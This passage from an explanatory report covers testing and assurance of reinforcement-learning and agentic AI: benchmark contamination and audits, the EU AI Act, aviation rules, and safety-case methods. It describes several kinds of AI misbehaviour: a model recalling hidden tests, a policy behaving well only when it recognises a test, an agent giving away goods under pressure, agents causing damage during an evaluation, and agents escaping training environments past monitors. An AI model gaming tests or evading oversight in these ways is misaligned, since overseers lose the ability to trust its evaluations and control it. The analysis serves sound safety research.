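The search targets *functional faults*, in which the system enters an unsafe state. Zolfagharian distinguishes these from *reward faults*, in which the system earns too little reward, for example by arriving late. A car that runs a red light to save time commits a functional fault but may earn more reward, so a tester who looked only for low-reward episodes could miss the fault.

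A search produces examples of failure but not a failure rate. If 40 of 1,000 searched episodes end in a crash, the crash rate in normal use could be far below 4%, because the algorithm looked for crashes. The most likely failure path is only one path, and a million less likely ones may together contribute more risk. Lee and colleagues also note that methods of this kind cannot generally prove that no failures exist.

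### Separate environments and leaked answers

For years, researchers trained and tested game-playing policies on the same games, so a high score could reflect memorised levels. OpenAI's Procgen benchmark, released in 2019, made this easy to measure with 16 games, including CoinRun, that generate their levels at random. Developers train a policy on a fixed set of levels and test it on others. Policies trained on few levels did much worse on new ones, and in some games closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels.

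The delivery vehicle was given a new layout in each training episode, so it had little chance to memorise any. A team can keep test layouts separate from training layouts by reserving a range of random seeds for testing. But the developers and the verification team used the same simulator, so new layouts cannot reveal an error that it makes in every layout. If the simulator overestimates the wheels' grip, it does so in all 1,750 test trials, and only a second simulator or the physical vehicle would expose the error.

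Separate environments are not enough if they all come from one part of the operating domain. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a traffic-light detector trained on images from Germany, the United States and Brazil. Its average precision (a combined measure of missed lights and false detections) was 0.85 on a German test set, but only 0.51 on an American one and 0.55 on a Brazilian one. The detector is not a reinforcement learner, but a driving policy that relied on it would receive less accurate detections in the American and Brazilian settings.

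For language models, the main threat to independence is contamination, when test problems or their solutions appear in the training data. Researchers can measure it by comparing models' scores on the original test with their scores on a new one of the same kind and difficulty. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites GSM1k, a re-creation of a well-known set of school mathematics problems, on which models' accuracy dropped by up to 8%. An agent with web access can also look up answers during the test, so a benchmark may become unreliable even if it was uncontaminated when written.

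OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) tested directly for contamination. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives the code and a description of the problem, and passes if its repair satisfies hidden tests. For each problem, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the solution and up to 15 turns to draw out what another model remembered. All three models tested, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, reproduced the original repair or exact details of the description for some problems. Google's model did so for one problem when given little more than its identification number.

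This shows that the models had seen some of the problems, but not how many points they gained from it. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company's reviewers considered almost impossible. These are worth 6.2 percentage points, which hints at the size of the gain. For one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description did not clearly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that a later version of the software had introduced this parameter, and added, "Hidden tests will check new behavior."

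That remark also shows that a model can recognise a test, which undermines independence even if the model has never seen the problem. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution fully only while a test was running. A trained policy could learn something similar without anyone intending it, if misbehaviour reduced its reward only in environments that looked like tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of ordinary tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of tests. The measured rate would be 1%, and more trials of the same kind would make that estimate more precise without correcting it.

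A developer can reduce this risk by building tests from records of real use, and then check the result by training a simple classifier to distinguish test tasks from real ones. If the classifier can tell them apart, the model probably can too. The developer can also compare behaviour in the test with a sample of behaviour after release, which catches differences whatever their cause.

### What the benchmark audits of 2026 found

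An independent test is still useless if its scoring is wrong. In 2026, several organisations audited tests that AI companies were using to report progress. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how OpenAI examined SWE-bench Verified and then its recommended successor, SWE-Bench Pro. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports the research institute Epoch AI's review of FrontierMath, its own collection of very hard mathematics problems. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-examined six physics benchmarks. The audits sampled different things, so their percentages are not comparable.

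| Benchmark | What the auditors examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 problems, which the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs | Material flaws in at least 59.4% of the 138 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | All 731 public tasks with an automatic filter, then the 286 it flagged in depth | 200 broken tasks in an agent-assisted review, 249 in a review by engineers |
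| FrontierMath | The whole set, originally 350 problems | Errors in 42%, with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed |
| Six physics benchmarks | Cases that the benchmarks had scored as errors | Flaws in the benchmark itself behind 63% of the audited cases |

The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems. OpenAI selected problems that a strong model often failed, and faulty tests are one reason for failing, so the figure cannot be extended to SWE-bench Verified as a whole. The 82 problems with faulty tests make up 16.4% of the full set. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description did not mention. For example, one test required a function with a particular name, so a correct repair under any other name failed. In 18.8%, the tests checked extra features. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also covered two others.

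If those 82 problems are impossible without inside knowledge, the highest score any model can reach without it is 83.6%. The best published score was already 80.9%, so little room remained to measure progress.

OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken, and it withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. Five engineers reviewed each of the 286 flagged tasks, but nobody reviewed the other 445 as closely, so the estimate could miss faults there. An independent audit of the whole set, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* on the forum LessWrong, judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its coding index in mid-June.

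Some of the broken tasks have tests that check so little that an incomplete repair passes. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agent-assisted review in 4.1%. The remaining broken tasks, roughly a quarter of the benchmark, have tests that are too strict or instructions that are incomplete or misleading. The best model scored 80.3%, so even if it solved every task outside this quarter, it must also have passed some inside it, whether by guessing what the tests required, working it out from the surrounding code or remembering it. A high score on such a benchmark therefore partly measures those abilities.

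Unpublished test problems can still contain errors, as FrontierMath shows. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, the 12 June update addressed errors in 42% of them. FrontierMath is also not fully independent. Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI funded its development and has exclusive access to part of it, so other companies' models are not tested on quite equal terms.

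Automated auditing can check far more tests. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, ran an auditing agent on 168 benchmarks and found critical issues in over 25.7% of the tasks it evaluated. They checked the agent's precision, the share of flagged problems that are real, against expert reviews and independent reports. Precision does not measure how many faults the agent missed.

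Most of these audits are better at finding correct answers that a benchmark rejects than wrong answers it accepts. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) acknowledges this limitation. It audits 150 runs from five benchmarks in which an agent operates a computer, all of which the benchmarks had scored as failures, so it provides no estimate of false passes. For a benchmark that compares capabilities, false failures may be the larger problem, and the physics audit concludes that they made models look considerably weaker than they are. In a safety test, a false pass is more dangerous because it can put an unsafe system into use.

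A requirement on scoring should therefore cover both kinds of error. The audit of 300 accepted and 300 rejected answers suggested for rewards would also suit test results. By the rule of three, finding no mistakes in 300 randomly chosen passes would show with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of passes are false. That is adequate for the delivery vehicle's arrival rate but not for a claim of one failure in a million, because one false pass in 100,000 could hide ten times the permitted number of failures.

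## What laws, standards and assurance methods ask for, and whether they fit reinforcement learning

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, makes data quality, accuracy and robustness legal duties for high-risk AI systems. High-risk systems are either systems for listed uses, such as education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, or products and safety components of products that already need an outside assessment under EU product-safety law.

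Providers, the companies that develop such systems and put them on the market, do not have to comply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. According to its preamble, delays in technical standards and national authorities made compliance harder than expected. The duties for listed uses now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. The last of the new dates is 2 August 2028, for AI in regulated products, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026).

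The amendment also narrows the term "safety component", which affects many learned controllers. A component now qualifies only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. A system meant solely to optimise performance or automate a task does not qualify, even inside a regulated product. The power-grid agent that switches lines to relieve overloads is probably a safety component if its provider describes it as preventing dangerous blackouts. A provider who describes it as making better use of existing lines could argue that it is not, although the agent and the consequences of its failure would be the same.

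### The duties on data and performance

Article 10 of the Act, as amended (European Commission, *Article 10*), requires training, validation and testing data sets to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Providers judge these qualities against the system's intended purpose and the setting where people will use it. They must also manage how they collect and label the data, state their assumptions about what the data represent, look for harmful biases, and identify gaps.

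The Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters, such as the weights of a network. Validation data help developers tune the training. Testing data are used in an independent evaluation to confirm the expected performance before release, according to the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 10*. For the delivery vehicle, the developers' 1,000 trials come closest to validation data, because they can use these trials to choose between candidate policies. The verification team's 750 withheld trials fit the definition of testing data.

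Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in all three throughout the system's life. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that the European Commission told the standards bodies to understand "accuracy" as the system's ability to perform the task it was designed for, not as the share of correct predictions. This definition suits reinforcement learning well, since a success rate per mission measures that ability. Providers must also list their metrics, justify them, and state the accuracy they expect overall and for relevant groups of people.

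On robustness, Article 15 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Its cybersecurity rules cover inputs designed to make a model err and attempts to corrupt training data. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) summarises a further rule, which requires providers of systems that continue to learn after release to limit the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs through feedback loops. For example, if a program sends more police patrols to one district, the patrols will record more crime there, and the program will learn from those records and send still more patrols.

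The vehicle's weights stay fixed after training, so the rule on continued learning does not apply to it. But its outputs still influence its inputs, because every turn of the wheels changes the next sensor readings. A controller that keeps learning learns from this loop, so the provider cannot remove it. The provider can, however, test each updated policy before it takes control and keep the previous version as a fallback.

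### Whether simulated experience is training data

Article 10 would have little effect on reinforcement learning if simulated experience did not count as training data. The argument that it does count has three premises:

1. Article 10 covers systems whose developers train a model with data.
2. Training data are data used to fit the model's learnable parameters.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm fits its parameters to records of simulated steps.

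The third premise is literally true. Each step of the vehicle's training produces a record of the state, action, reward and next state. The DDPG algorithm normally stores these records in a replay buffer, draws random batches from it, and adjusts both networks to fit them.

The main objection is to the first premise. The article places its duties on data *sets*, requires developers to build the system "on the basis of" them, and applies "whenever such data sets are used". This wording suggests a collection that exists before training and that someone can inspect, clean and correct. Before training, the vehicle's developers had only a simulator, a reward function and a plan for 500 episodes.

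However, the article does not specify when a data set has to come into existence, and using timing as the test would have odd results. DDPG keeps its records for a long time, while PPO, another common algorithm, discards them after a few updates. If only a lasting collection counted, the same simulator could be covered or not depending on how the program manages its memory. A hospital that trained a dosing policy on patient records would have to meet every requirement in Article 10, while a competitor that trained one on simulated patients might have none to meet for its training, even if its simulator was badly wrong.

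A better reply to the objection is that many of the duties concern the process that produces the data, and a provider can carry these out for a simulator. The table applies several of them to the delivery vehicle.

| Duty in Article 10 | What the provider could document |
|---|---|
| Collection and origin | Versions of the simulator and policy, placement rule, random seeds |
| Labelling and preparation | The reward function and the reasons for its penalties |
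| Assumptions | That simulated wheels and sensors behave like real ones |
| Quantity and suitability | Why 500 episodes should be enough |
| Bias from outputs that influence later inputs | How the learner's own choices change what it experiences |
| Gaps | Few starts near the obstacle, no wet floors, no sensor faults |

The requirement that data be representative fits reinforcement learning less easily, because good training data for a controller often deliberately over-represent dangerous situations. Adding episodes that start near the obstacle would make the vehicle's training less typical of ordinary missions but probably more useful. The article leaves room for this because it requires "appropriate statistical properties" and lets a provider meet the criteria through a combination of data sets. One batch of episodes could reflect ordinary missions and another the rare dangerous ones.

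The provider would also need the training log, because a sound plan may fail to produce the intended experience. With that addition, the broad reading seems right to treat simulated experience as training data, whose quality a provider can show through the simulator, the reward and the log. Enforcement has not yet settled the question because the high-risk duties have not started to apply.

The duties on testing data apply even on the narrow reading. Article 10 applies them to systems that involve no training, so exempting a trained policy would be strange. The trials withheld for testing the vehicle would have to represent its intended use, including the places where its missions start.

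### Standards in preparation

The Act leaves the technical detail to harmonised European standards, which CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request. Using them is voluntary. Once the EU has listed a standard in its Official Journal, a provider who follows it is presumed to have met the corresponding duty, which shifts much of the burden of argument away from the provider.

The standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, was still in preparation when Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues described it in 2026. They expect it to explain how to select, measure and document metrics, but to let providers choose acceptable error rates. Two further reports on accuracy deal with computer vision and language tasks, which don't include controllers that have to be judged over a whole mission.

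The same joint committee also works on data quality. In the slides *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, Davenport (2025), who heads one of the committee's working groups, quotes the article as it stood in June 2025, when the quality criteria were in paragraphs 2 to 5. A year later, the amendment deleted paragraph 5 and referred to a new Article 4a instead. People drafting standards for the Act therefore have to keep up with changes in the law as well as in the technology.

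International standards exist on both subjects. The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data quality for analytics and machine learning, with separate parts on terminology, measures, management requirements, processes and governance. The part on processes includes reinforcement learning in its scope. The series can help a team organise its checks, but it does not specify how many of the vehicle's episodes should start near the obstacle.

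ISO/IEC 24029 covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 gives an overview of assessment methods, and Part 2 deals with formal methods, such as proofs that bound a network's outputs. Tamponi and colleagues expect Part 3 to add tests and metrics, but doubt that one extension can provide enough detail for every kind of use.

### Criticisms of the rules

Tamponi and colleagues argue that Article 15 sets general aims without parameters, metrics or thresholds. Part 1 of ISO/IEC 24029 does not supply these, since it describes robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which no system can do. Tamponi and colleagues propose that providers state which aspect of performance must remain stable and which disturbances it must withstand. General standards would supply shared terms, and standards for each field would identify the relevant risks. A public collection of methods and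 benchmarks, to which providers could contribute, would keep the guidance current.

This would be a clear improvement, but their account still centres on predictions. They start from the idea that a robust model's output changes little when its input changes little, then refine this to stable performance under small input disturbances. The starting idea is wrong for the delivery vehicle, because if the obstacle is straight ahead, moving it a centimetre to the right may correctly change a right turn into a left turn. The refined version is better but leaves out disturbances to actions and dynamics, which a standard for controllers would also have to cover.

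Gardhouse and colleagues focus on AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. They consider accuracy, consistency and robustness conceptually ill-suited as proxies for an agent's performance, though robustness comes closest. Their opening example is an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a small office vending machine. Claude sourced products that employees wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to anyone who pressed for them, and lost money over the month. An improved version later lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices, where it gave away a games console.

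No single output explains these losses, and a test that marked each reply as right or wrong could have missed them. A test of accuracy in the Commission's sense, the ability to do the intended task, would have detected them. For example, a requirement such as "make a profit in at least 90% of simulated months, with customers who try to obtain discounts" would have exposed the weakness. The criticism is more convincing about the Act's basic structure. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act depends on systems having clear boundaries, stable risks and a clear division of responsibility. An agent that can use any website has no obvious operating domain from which to draw test cases. Many agents also fall outside the high-risk category, so Articles 10 and 15 would not apply to them.

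*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) splits Articles 8 to 15 into 111 candidate requirements and removes those that impose no separate duty on a provider or user, leaving 87. Four raters sorted these into requirements about AI-specific risks, processes and documents. Only a minority directly addressed AI-specific risks. The raters were engineers and AI researchers, so lawyers might classify some requirements differently. Still, the result suggests that a provider could meet most of the requirements without learning much about how its policy behaves.

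*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) links the duties to concrete activities to make them easier to check. For robustness, it lists stress tests, monitoring for changes in the data, fault injection and adversarial testing, all of which a team could apply to the vehicle. For accuracy and uncertainty, it lists only calibration, which checks whether a model's confidence matches its performance. The vehicle's network outputs two wheel speeds and no confidence, so the nearest equivalent would be to compare the critic's predicted returns with the actual ones, but this would not measure how often the vehicle arrives. The paper presents its list as a starting point, and for reinforcement learning the list needs measures that cover whole episodes.

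### Aviation rules

Aviation regulators have more experience than most with certifying software, but they have taken up reinforcement learning late. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, which it presents as a response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the specifications cover supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist people or work in a team with them. EASA left reinforcement learning for a later extension.

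EASA (2026) then took a first step towards that extension by releasing a proposed third issue of its concept paper on AI, which adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. The new issue also covers "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. It is technical guidance. The agency invited comments until 12 August 2026 and still has to consolidate the text after the consultation.

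EASA is developing its formal rules separately from its guidance. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that comments on the November proposal closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet published its responses. EASA had planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation, and AVweb still describes this as a future step. Anyone who wants to certify a learned flight controller can consult draft guidance on reinforcement learning, but the rules EASA has proposed so far do not cover reinforcement learning.

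EASA's existing framework partly fits reinforcement learning. EASA asks for evidence that a system performs its intended function safely within its declared operating domain, including robustness tests, performance monitoring and version control. A reinforcement learning team could supply all of this evidence. The parts on data fit less well because they concern collection, selection, labelling and representativeness. In describing the aims of the concept paper's second issue, EASA also refers to the completeness of the data sets used for training and verification. A team that trains in a simulator would have to work out what these terms mean for its training, as it would for Article 10.

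### AMLAS-RL and its documents

Laws and standards mostly specify what a provider has to achieve. An assurance method describes how to build the supporting assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. AMLAS, developed at the University of York, is such a method for supervised learning, and AMLAS-RL adapts it to reinforcement learning.

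AMLAS-RL has six stages. Each produces documents for the next, as well as its own part of the argument.

| Stage | Main documents | For the delivery vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety scoping | Descriptions of the system and its environment, safety requirements | Limits on arrival, unsafe zones and collisions |
| 2. Safety requirements | Requirements on the learned component | The same three, unchanged |
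| 3. Data management | Data requirements and their justification; training, internal test and verification plans | 500 initial episodes, 1,000 internal trials, 750 withheld trials and a model check |
| 4. Model learning | Development log, trained model, internal test results | A DDPG policy that passed the developers' tests |
| 5. Verification | Verification results and log | Worse results near the obstacle |
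| 6. Deployment | Integration test results, log of erroneous behaviour | Planned, but the vehicle did not get this far |

The first stage is the same as in AMLAS. In the second, engineers normally translate a requirement on the whole system into one on the learned component, such as turning "do not hit pedestrians" into a limit on missed detections. With reinforcement learning, the system and component requirements are often the same. Imrie and colleagues instead use this stage to identify requirements that conflict with the task. Keeping out of unsafe zones can lengthen the route, so they told the engineers that this requirement and the one on collisions would probably involve trade-offs.

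The biggest change comes in stage 3, where three plans replace the data sets. Stage 5 stays mostly the same, except that the verification team works from one of these plans and should look for situations that expose reward hacking. In stage 6, the log of erroneous behaviour has to record sequences of steps. If the vehicle crashes, the wheel speeds at impact may be normal because the turn that caused the crash came 30 steps earlier.

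One strand of the vehicle's argument might look like this:

- Claim: the vehicle collides with the obstacle in at most 10% of missions.
- Context: all objects start at random positions.
- Evidence: 27 collisions in the verification team's 500 random trials, which puts the top of the 95% interval below 8%.
- Assumption: the simulator matches the vehicle.
- Unresolved doubt: starts near the obstacle, where the interval reaches 10.9%.

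Laying the argument out this way helps a reviewer see where to attack it. Someone who doubts the simulator can ask for evidence on that assumption without disputing the trials. But the form does not make the evidence stronger, and an assumption nobody thought of will not appear on the list.

Imrie and colleagues sent the vehicle back from stage 5 to stage 3 because of its results near the obstacle. The team would have to reconsider the training, test and verification plans. This result is useful because the developers' own tests had given no reason to stop.

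Stage 3 may not have been the right stage to return to. More episodes near the obstacle will not resolve the ambiguity in the limit on unsafe zones, because that ambiguity comes from stages 1 and 2. AMLAS-RL takes the requirements from stage 1 as correct and leaves their justification to the wider safety case. In stage 2, the team decided that the requirements needed no further translation, and so missed a chance to clarify what "longer than 20 timesteps" meant.

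There are few other worked cases. Imrie and colleagues mention one by Sivakumar and colleagues, who built a safety case for a reinforcement learning component on a small physical car. Sivakumar and colleagues applied three stages of AMLAS to an existing component, so their work could not influence its early design. Imrie and colleagues plan to repeat their own example with a physical robot, which would test the assumption about the simulator for the first time.

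### SAFE-RL and its three users

An assurance case starts from a claim, and people who want the claim to be true may look mainly for evidence that supports it. Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, try to avoid this with SAFE-RL, a framework in which developers instead answer questions and justify each answer. The questions are grouped under ten subgoals, which fall under three goals: readiness for the real world, risk management, and human control.

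The framework lists 17 questions under its ten subgoals. Dearstyne and colleagues count 7 questions for robustness, 6 for generalisation, 10 for safety and 4 for transparency. These counts total 27, probably because some questions serve more than one purpose and are counted each time.

Three people applied SAFE-RL to their own work. Two were co-authors, one working on keeping drones from colliding with each other and the other on drone routes and battery use. The third was an outside expert working on small ground vehicles. Dearstyne and colleagues print the three people's answers to two of the questions.

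| User | Can the system detect unfamiliar or adversarial situations? | Does the human overseer see the critical factors? |
|---|---|---|
| Co-author, collision avoidance | Yes, with a statistical distance and alarm thresholds | Yes, on a screen with planned paths, separation distances and errors |
| Co-author, routes | No complete answer; assumes that some detection is already on board | Yes, with paths, confidence and risks |
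| Outside expert, ground vehicles | Yes, with an algorithm based on the system's dynamics | Not applicable, since nobody oversees the system in use apart from those training it |

The first user's method is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual an observation $x$ is compared with training data of mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$:

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

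The Mahalanobis distance takes account of which readings normally move together. Suppose two neighbouring sensors have a correlation of 0.9. If both read one standard deviation too high, the distance is about 1.0. If one reads one standard deviation too high and the other one too low, the distance is about 4.5. Checking each sensor separately would make the two cases look equally ordinary.

A "yes" on this question shows only that a detector exists, not how many dangerous situations it catches or how often it raises false alarms. The framework would need those figures to support a safety claim. The second user's answer may be the most informative of the six, because it reveals a gap that the team can fill. The outside expert answered "not applicable", but the question still matters because a system without an overseer needs some other protection.

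The trial provides little evidence about whether SAFE-RL works for others. The two co-authors had already reviewed the framework, and their comments led to five new questions. The outside expert had also helped revise it. A fairer trial would give the questions to teams that had no part in writing them, then compare the gaps those teams found with the gaps an independent reviewer found in the same systems.

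### Safety cases for the training run itself

AMLAS-RL and SAFE-RL mainly prepare a system for use. This focus makes sense when training takes place in a simulator that can harm nobody, but it is inadequate for a language-model agent that has access to computers during training or evaluation. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents caused damage during an evaluation. An assurance case completed just before release would come too late to prevent such an incident. The AI Act's accuracy and robustness requirements, which a system must meet before it goes on the market, have the same limitation.

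A developer could instead require a safety case before a training run starts, and again before it continues past set points. The claim would be narrower than for a finished product: "Training for another 10,000 steps is acceptably safe in this environment." The evidence would cover how the environment is isolated, how the run is monitored, and how quickly staff can stop it.

The policy changes throughout the training run, so tests of its behaviour go out of date. A model that made no attempt to leave its environment at step 1,000 may have learned to do so by step 5,000. Claims that hold for any policy are more useful, such as that the training computers have no internet connection. Where the task requires a connection, the assurance case has to rely on filters and monitors, and the developer has to renew the evidence about them as the model becomes more capable.

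The risk also grows with the length of the run. Suppose an agent tries to leave its environment in one episode in 100,000, and a monitor misses 1% of these attempts. In a run of ten million episodes, the developer should expect about 100 attempts, including one that the monitor misses. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one undetected attempt is about 63%. To show with 95% confidence that the agent attempts this no more than once in 100,000 episodes, the developer would need about 300,000 earlier episodes without an attempt, and those episodes would come from an earlier policy.

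Such a case can show that the developer has considered how the run might go wrong and prepared a response, but not that the list of dangers is complete. If the company that profits from continuing the run also judges the case, it has a reason to accept weak evidence, so an outside reviewer would need access to the logs and the authority to stop it.

### Evidence that these approaches improve safety

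The AI Act's high-risk duties have not taken effect, so nobody can yet compare accidents before and after. The aviation material on reinforcement learning is still a draft. The direct evidence for the assurance methods consists of worked examples.

The delivery vehicle is the best of these examples, because the procedure exposed a weakness that the developers had missed. The weakness emerged in 250 trials near the obstacle, run by people who were looking for failures, and a team could run such trials without the other documents. It is plausible that the procedure made the trials more likely by requiring a separate verification plan, but one example cannot show this. Imrie and colleagues do not report retraining the vehicle, so it is unknown whether returning to stage 3 would have made it safer.

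An experiment could answer the question more directly by giving many teams the same simulator with the same hidden hazard and having half of them follow the procedure. Researchers would then count how many teams in each group released a vehicle that failed near the hazard. If 50% of the teams without the procedure and 20% of those with it released such a vehicle, the experiment would need about 36 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Student teams and a cheap simulator would make this affordable, but the result might not apply to companies with experienced safety engineers.
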